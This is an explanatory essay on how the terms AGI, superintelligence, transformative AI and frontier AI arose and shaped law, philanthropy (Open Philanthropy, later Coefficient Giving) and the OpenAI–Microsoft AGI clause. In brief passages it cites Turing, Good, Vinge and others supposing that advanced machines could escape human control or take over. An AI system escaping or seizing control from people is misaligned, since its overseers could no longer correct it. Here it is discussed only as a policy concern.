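# How the words AGI, transformative AI, frontier AI and superintelligence shaped AI policy and the framing of risk

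## Where the four terms came from and how a word can affect policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence, transformative AI and frontier AI are four terms for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, funders, companies and governments began using them at different times and for different purposes, and have since written them into charters, contracts, laws and open letters. The terms overlap but are not synonyms. Governments have also made different choices among these and related terms. The United Kingdom focused its 2023 AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI", the European Union wrote "general-purpose AI" into its AI Act, and since September 2026 the US executive branch has used the name "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law defines as AI.

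The legal researcher Matthijs Maas argues that terms shape what policymakers look at, and that in a statute the choice of term "may make or break the resulting legal regime". He makes this case in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms.

### Artificial general intelligence

AGI usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build products molecule by molecule with machines that copy themselves. He used AGI to mean systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can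 replace a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

Gubrud worried about an arms race. He argued that reliance on people slowed weapons development during the Cold War, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A state that replaced them with machines could order a fully automated war industry into action without delay, and its rivals would feel pressure to move first. He knew the argument that intelligent machines might escape human control, but a powerful technology divided between hostile states frightened him more.

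Gubrud's paper played no part in the term's later spread. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel first saw Gubrud's paper some years after the book came out in 2005.

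The meaning of AGI has kept changing. Goertzel's early description included some self-understanding and self-control, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term in the newsletter jasmi.news. Later definitions shifted toward what an observer could measure, above all performance at human jobs. Maas lists about twenty definitions based on the tasks a system can perform, and a few more based on economic value.

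### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The idea is older than the term. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

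Good's paper, excerpted on the website organism.earth, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the idea mainly as a warning. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that line in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not followed the thought to its worst consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

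The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most later writers start from. He was at work on it in December 1997, a month after Gubrud's conference. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The definition left open whether the thing was conscious and whether it ran on a computer or on cultured brain tissue. It did exclude companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. (Nobody, he pointed out, can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

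Other writers have since raised and lowered the threshold for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of people, a comparison Bostrom had set aside. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as one concept and defines it in words close to Bostrom's. A military reader who learned the terms there would miss the difference between a machine that equals people and one that far surpasses them.

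### Transformative AI, frontier AI and two technical terms

Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, however it works. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the term became common in policy in 2023.

Both often appear beside two more technical expressions, "foundation model" and "training compute". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten because the numbers are so large. Some definitions of a frontier model combine the two. Maas quotes one that covers any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26" operations.

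### One system under four terms

Each term classifies AI by a different property. Suppose a system can do almost any office job as well as an experienced professional, but no better. It can write software, audit accounts, draft contracts and keep a project going for months. When it is released, it is the best model on the market, but licensing rules keep most firms from using it. Ten years later, the rules are gone, the economy has changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution, and competitors sell far stronger models.

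| Term | What decides whether a system qualifies | At release | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Range of ability, measured against people | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Level of ability, above the best people in nearly every field | No | No |
| Transformative AI | Effect on society | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Rank among current models | Yes | No |

Two of the four answers change over the decade, though the system's code stays the same. Other definitions of the same terms would change more of the answers. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that tests AI models, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on projects that last months. The office system meets that definition. It does not meet the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because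 it only equals them. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, calls AI transformative if it is *powerful enough* to transform society, and gives the example of a program that can do most remote jobs. By that definition, the office system is transformative on the first day, regardless of licensing rules. If a million copies worked together better than any large company, they might also meet the standard for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, even if no single copy could outthink a good accountant.

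"Frontier" also has several definitions. Maas found three: a threshold of training compute, a comparison with the best existing models, and a fixed list of dangerous capabilities. The compute threshold itself varies. One that he quotes starts at 2 × 10^24 operations and another at 10^26, so a model trained with 10^25 operations is a frontier model under the lower threshold but not the higher one. If the office system could help someone build a biological weapon, the list of dangerous capabilities would still cover it after ten years, even though better models had since been built and it no longer counted as frontier by comparison with them.

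None of these labels shows whether a system is dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system could meet economic definitions of AGI without independently pursuing goals, which is the behavior that worries safety researchers. Dangerous capabilities may also arrive before any system meets any definition of AGI.

### Five ways a word can matter

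**Scope.** A law applies to whatever its definitions cover. If it leaves a term undefined, courts in many countries use the ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists had in mind. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should exclude cases that need no regulation, include those that do, and be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, and officials should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. It should also remain usable as technology advances.

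Some of these requirements have legal force. Under the EU's principle of proportionality, lawmakers may not do more than their objective requires, so a definition that includes harmless systems is open to challenge. US courts can strike down a statute so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

Schuett concluded that existing definitions of "AI" itself fail the first three requirements, are debatable on the next two and meet only the last. A definition based on achieving goals covers a game-playing program but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. He advised defining a law's scope by the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risk, instead of using the term "AI".

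The four terms do no better by the same standards. AGI and superintelligence are both defined by comparison with human intelligence, whose own definition is disputed. A regulator cannot know before release whether a system will transform society, so "transformative AI" is close to useless for deciding who needs permission to launch a product. Training compute does well on precision and ease of use, but thresholds based on it become outdated. Maas gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which first defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade. Ordinary words can fail too. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically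 placing them in orbit.

A term can act as a **trigger** when a contract or rule uses it to name an event that starts or ends a duty or right. Both sides must be able to recognise that event, which is hard with a word like AGI. The jasmi.news history predicts that some company will simply declare that it has reached AGI, perhaps while raising money, and that everyone will then argue over whether it has. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid this problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their stricter precautions start when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, regardless of whether it has general intelligence.

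Defining a technology by one feature marks that feature as important, and people tend to look for risks related to it. Maas cites a survey by Krafft and colleagues in which AI researchers favoured definitions of AI based on technical function, while policymakers favoured ones based on human-like performance. Krafft's group suggested that this preference might draw policymakers' attention to future threats. Similarly, a focus on training compute leads to policies about chips and data centres.

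In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a broader version of this claim by comparing three manifestos that tell competing stories about AI's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and wants development halted or strictly controlled. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation and stagnation as the real dangers. The Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with communities that AI already harms, and defends their right to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story makes some policies look like the only sensible ones. However, they read only one text per group, and a close reading of manifestos cannot show that any official acted on them.

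Wargames come closer to providing evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in exercises Predd, Chessen and Smith ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations "varied dramatically" with their definition of AGI. The recommendations also varied with how much time participants thought they had, so the definition was not the only influence. The early history is another reason for caution, because it suggests that the risk people associate with a word depends a good deal on who is using it. Gubrud connected AGI with arms races, while Goertzel connected it with a research programme. Good hoped that his ultraintelligent machine would save humanity, but Vinge thought the same machine would end human control.

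People who disagree about the future can sign the same text if its key word is vague enough. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. It did not specify which AI, so a signatory could have had in mind superintelligence or the next few generations of chatbots. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts were in fact deeply divided over whether AGI would be good or bad, and over whether it would transform society at all.

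STOA (2021), the European Parliament's science and technology foresight service, warned that using the single word "AI" for technologies with very different effects can also make disagreements look larger than they are. Two people may argue over "AI" when one is thinking of medical scans and the other of autonomous weapons. A loose word is probably most useful in a short declaration of concern, where nobody has to apply it to a specific case. Maas adds that a policy field can function with loose terms, as environmental policy does even though "the environment" has no sharp boundaries.

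A grand word can attract investors, staff and political attention. Governments as well as companies are susceptible to such language. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe research by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such promises lock governments in because their investments must then produce returns. The same word can put off other audiences. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treated talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursued it seriously. Similarly, Maas argues that a term that sounds speculative can delay regulation even if the technology is close.

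### How to tell whether the word made the difference

A new word and a new policy often appear together, and the word may have done nothing. Three questions help to separate the cases.

One way to judge whether a word affected a policy is to ask how the text would have differed with another available word. Suppose a law covers every model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and calls these "frontier models". Calling them "large models" instead would not change which companies the law covers, because the number determines that. If the law gave no number, the word "frontier" would matter a great deal, because a court would have to decide what it meant.

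One test of a word's effect on policy is whether something else changed after the new word came into use, such as a legal duty, a budget, a contract or public opinion. A speech that uses the new word shows only that the word has spread.

New models, elections, lobbying and the standing of the people who speak can also change policy, regardless of the terms used.

The extinction statement illustrates these questions. Fisher and Severini report that less than two weeks after its release, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed initiatives toward global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. So at least the UN's agenda changed. The choice of word may have helped. Guterres spoke of alarm over "generative AI", which was already on sale, and he could easily connect the two because the statement said only "AI". A statement about superintelligence would have been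 harder to connect to existing products. But there are stronger explanations for the speed of his response. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science, who had left Google that month, and the statement compared AI with nuclear war, a comparison Guterres repeated.

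## "Transformative AI" as a funder's term

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was studying the dangers of advanced AI before it had its own name for the technology. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The field was small at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early overview, reported that two institutes working on the subject had budgets of about $1 million a year each. Coefficient Giving's copy of the overview describes the AI in question as systems that could perform "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform", which is close to the usual meaning of AGI.

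### Karnofsky's definition

Nine months later the foundation switched to a different criterion. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold for transformative AI at "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

The comparison followed from how the foundation chooses causes. It considers how many people a problem affects and how deeply, and Karnofsky thought it worth asking whether any given cause could matter as much as the most significant developments in history. He expected the answer to be no for most causes. He had in mind the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Two such transitions had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss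 another as impossible.

Karnofsky admitted that this left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without their help, to develop the technology behind such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

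Neither definition required consciousness or emotions, and Karnofsky deliberately set aside debates about them. AI could also be transformative without being AGI, because it did not need the full range of human abilities. A system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and still be unable to do many things that any adult can do. However, the definition still relied partly on comparison with people, because its conditions about science and jobs measured AI against human workers.

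### From the definition to the grants

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In the same month, he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would make AI risk a major priority for 2016. He wrote that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

The foundation's choice of which risks to work on depended a good deal on criteria other than this definition. Mass automation of jobs fits the definition, yet Karnofsky gave unemployment and inequality lower priority than misuse and accidents. He expected job losses to come gradually and do less extreme damage, and he thought other people were already giving them somewhat more attention. He also believed that a globally catastrophic accident was plausible only with some kinds of transformative AI.

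At first the foundation committed more staff time than money to the priority, because Karnofsky was not sure it would find very large grants to make. Some early grants were tiny by later standards, including $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that now takes around 100 people at a time.

The largest sums are recent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field). The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.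 Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported in September 2026 that the foundation was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all causes, so AI would account for about half.

The foundation now makes many of these grants through a fund called *Navigating Transformative AI*, which has made more than 570 grants, according to its page. An Open Philanthropy newsletter had already used that name for the AI programme before the foundation became Coefficient Giving and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

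Karnofsky's own evidence suggests that he might have reached the same priority with a different word. He cited a 2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked leading AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers' median date for a 10% chance of such AI was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Both dates fell within Karnofsky's 20 years, even though he considered this a stricter concept than transformative AI. He did not trust the survey much, because he suspected that people had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long conversations about technical obstacles with three researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. But he wrote that his forecast depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which did not require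 copying most of what a human brain does. The broad definition let him count those routes. With superintelligence as the standard, he could well have given a lower probability and a lower priority.

The later growth in funding is harder to credit to the term, which had stayed the same since 2016. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but within months the foundation was on course to almost triple it. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency to rapid progress in AI, the rising revenue of AI companies, and an expected wave of new donations that the field needs time to prepare for. Grants for technical safety research alone had already risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger attributed that increase to better models, which had made safety experiments more practical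 and left money and talent as the main shortages.

A second funder has adopted the term. In 2026 EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million in seed money. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. EA Funds attributed this limit to a lack of opportunities and in-house expertise, so it probably decided on the narrower scope first and then chose a name to match.

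### Forecasts and the size of the change

The definition gave the foundation's researchers an event to forecast. Karnofsky's 20 years ended in 2036, and the foundation kept using that date. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, looked for something easier to measure. In 2020 she described transformative AI as software that would cause "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" if people used it wherever it was profitable. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, it would then grow by 30% a year and double in less than three years instead of about 23. Cotra later explained that the software would still count as transformative if people chose to use it for military advantage instead of growth.

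Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it. They often imagined a much smaller change. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something more modest. To show the scale the foundation meant, he charted six measures of human power and wellbeing across recorded history. The change after the Industrial Revolution was far greater than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. He also confirmed that the foundation's AI grants were "narrowly focused" on AI that might cause a change of that size.

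Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what made a change radical. Another covered everything between single-task systems and superintelligence. Meanwhile, consultants and the White House were saying that AI was already transforming business. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), an early abstract of the paper, noted that some writers had in mind a change like the one electricity brought, while others meant something far more drastic.

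Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to keep the term "transformative AI" and preferred it to AGI because AI could have extreme effects without matching human abilities. They proposed dividing it into levels, all of which involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
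|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one part of society | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Wider use of existing surveillance tools or autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Better language models, or systems that automate decisions |
| Radically transformative | Most important parts of life, with a sharp shift in measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

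The scheme separates claims that people had been conflating, but it also gives "transformative AI" a weaker meaning. It uses "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky called transformative AI, and "transformative AI" for something more like the change electricity brought. A minister who read both papers could agree to prepare for transformative AI without knowing which of the two changes to prepare for.

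### Growth, wages and who gains

Economists could easily take up the subject, because the term "transformative AI" refers to economic history and Cotra defines it by a growth rate. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek were using the term by 2021. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note in a revised version of their paper that economists generally expect the main effects of future AI to come from automating human labour, and that some think this could cause explosive growth. Businesses found new uses for displaced workers after earlier inventions, but a very fast change might not give businesses enough time to do so again.

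These questions focus on risks that the foundation had ranked lower in 2016. An economy could grow ten times as fast while most people's wages fell, if the gains went to the owners of the AI. This could happen without any malfunction or misuse of the technology. Karnofsky had acknowledged that automation could worsen inequality, and said his view of the priority of this risk could easily change.

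By 2026 the foundation was paying for more work on such questions. It renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, and Epoch planned to add programmes on the economics of AI. In June, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a call from Coefficient Giving titled "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI". The call offered $10–30 million for research, policy work and related projects, especially on the risks and benefits for people in low- and middle-income countries. The foundation was not looking for projects to build new AI tools for health. The sum was small, at most about 3% of what the foundation expected to commit to AI safety and security that year, but the term "transformative AI" now covered both preventing catastrophes and the question of who would share in the gains.

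### Choosing words for policymakers

A foundation's preferred term did not necessarily work with government officials. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a guide on a forum for effective altruists, compares six terms that people could use when urging governments to act on extreme AI risks. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, expected "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" to do worse than the other four with non-specialists, because the first was "jargon-y" and the second sounded like science fiction. The author's default was "advanced AI", which was neutral, although speakers would have to explain what counted as advanced. "General-purpose AI" sounded less speculative than AGI. "Frontier AI" suited discussions of the most capable current models, and the word "frontier" had been well received in Washington before, though one person associated it with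 colonialism.

The author did think jargon could be useful, because a dull technical term might avoid generating hype. The guide is good evidence that some advocates chose words for their effect on an audience and weighed accuracy against unwanted associations, but weaker evidence that their choices influenced governments. By the time it appeared, AI companies had already settled on "frontier", and a reader commented that the British government was using "frontier AI" in its plans for a summit.

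Coefficient Giving also varies its vocabulary. Its 2025 appeal to new donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, opens with "smarter-than-human" systems, while its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* refers to "advanced AI". Even the page for its Navigating Transformative AI fund warns of systems that may soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains, which is closer to superintelligence than to Karnofsky's definition. Grantees do not have to adopt the foundation's term either. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the aim as "aligning ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

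Governments have mostly written other terms into their rules, partly because "transformative AI" is jargon. It is also hard to judge a system's effect on society before its release, and the term does not clearly refer to a system. One expert quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* complained that people use it sometimes for a particular system and sometimes for a state of the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no agreement that any single technology had caused a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of inventions and social conditions. If AI has a similar effect, thousands of products may contribute to it, and no single developer will have released "the" transformative system.

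Their own definition requires only that a technology have the *potential* to transform society, so it can be applied before the results are known. In a statute, that would create a different problem, because the narrow level could already include surveillance software and armed drones, and companies could argue about what else might qualify. Karnofsky intended his detailed definition to help people judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. A foundation can rely on such judgement because it chooses its grants one at a time and owes nothing to applicants. A company facing a fine, however, would want to know in advance whether the law applied to its model.

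## AGI in OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, some of the rights OpenAI had sold to Microsoft by contract were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI. Billions of dollars therefore depended on an event that had no agreed test, and the two companies rewrote the arrangement several times before dropping it.

### The charter

In the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that outcome.

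A definition based on work is hard to apply, even though it needs no theory of intelligence or consciousness. Suppose a system outperforms lawyers, accountants and programmers at everything they do but cannot lay bricks or nurse a patient. Whether it can do "most" valuable work depends on whether physical jobs count and whether work is measured by hours, wages or kinds of task. The charter also leaves open whether the system must outperform the average worker or the best one, and whether it must have taken over the work or only be able to.

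The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

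OpenAI would have had to judge the rival's values, safety practices and odds of success. The charter gives nobody else the power to make those judgements or to demand that OpenAI keep its commitment. If OpenAI wanted to go on competing, it could conclude that the rival was not careful enough.

### How the clause worked

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation from that July. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. Building a product would raise money but change the company's focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, wording that excluded AGI itself.

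The contract stayed private until the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it runs to 36 pages and defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether a system was AGI. If the board decided that it was, Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and the other commercial terms would not cover the system, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology.

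The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let the nonprofit sell its research without selling AGI, which it existed to build. It also let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached, and therefore when the sale ended. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called this "a huge conflict of interest", although the board was supposed to consult Microsoft first.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this test as an addition to the definition based on work, so a system would have had to pass both.

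Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't show what a system can do. A popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs, and a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their claim on the technology until it earned enough to pay them in full. That looked a long way off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

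A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the clause had become much weaker before anyone formally changed it. Microsoft (2025) likewise described its access to OpenAI's IP, the revenue sharing and its exclusivity as lasting for the length of the contract, through 2030.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

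In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made AGI matter less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

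Several other terms still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's IP rights remained exclusive until AGI, and so did the sale of OpenAI's API through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. (The API is the interface through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software.)
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
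- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before a declaration of AGI, compute thresholds applied to its models.

Siegler doubted that a panel could settle a definition that the rest of the world, including the companies themselves, could not agree on. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raised the question of who would choose the experts. A panel picked by both companies might have been fairer than OpenAI's board, but its members would still have had to decide how much work counts as "most".

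On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they removed the consequences that such a determination would have had under the contract. OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. In *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), PitchBook puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028.

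The companies gave flexibility and certainty as their reasons, but both also had commercial motives. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), and Microsoft had begun to feel constrained, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. A revenue share that might stop whenever a panel reached a verdict would have been awkward to explain to buyers, though neither company gave that as a reason.

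*OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counts the April revision as at least the third since the start of 2025. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported on 28 July that the companies had revised the partnership "again", but this was probably a late report of the April deal, since it describes the same terms: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, free choice of cloud provider and capped payments through 2030.

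### One declaration under three sets of terms

Suppose OpenAI declares a new model to be AGI on 1 January 2028 and, where the terms require an expert panel, the panel confirms this on 1 July.

| | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's access to the new model | None | Through 2032, with safety guardrails | Through 2032 |
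| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Do not cover the new model | End | Ended in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue share | Does not cover the new model | Ends, with payments spread out | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |

Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft loses the most. On 1 January it can still sell the older models in its own products, but it has no right to the new one. OpenAI can use its most valuable technology as it likes, and may offer it to Microsoft's competitors. If the reported profit test also applies, OpenAI must show that its systems can earn about $100 billion, and Microsoft has every reason to dispute the figures.

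Under the October 2025 terms, little changes on 1 January, except that the compute thresholds stop applying to Microsoft's own attempts at AGI. On 1 July Microsoft loses its exclusive rights and, two and a half years early, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI also no longer has to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft can still use the new model, and any later ones, for another four and a half years. It also keeps its rights to the models' architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because these do not count as research methods under the agreement.

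Under the April 2026 terms, nothing happens on either date. OpenAI might still want to announce AGI for the publicity, but doing so would not lead to any payment between the two companies.

In 2019, the wording of the clause alone determined which models Microsoft could use. A date or a training-compute figure would have been easier to enforce, and the companies eventually settled on dates and a sum of money. But neither a date nor a compute figure would have fully served the nonprofit's aim, which was to hold back a particular kind of machine whenever it arrived.

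### Raising money for a nonprofit

OpenAI also used AGI to explain its unusual legal form, saying that AGI would take enormous sums to build and would be too important to leave to shareholders. The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 but soon found that its research needed far more money than donations would bring in. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm, which had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission and limited investors' returns to 100 times what they put in.

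That story did not persuade everyone at Microsoft. In internal emails disclosed in court documents and reported by GeekWire, senior executives discussed whether to keep supporting OpenAI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that on a visit a year earlier he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as a supply of interchangeable chips. In the same period, another executive noted that OpenAI's staff had been visiting Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Microsoft eventually invested, so its leaders may have cared less about AGI than about getting models to sell and keeping a customer.

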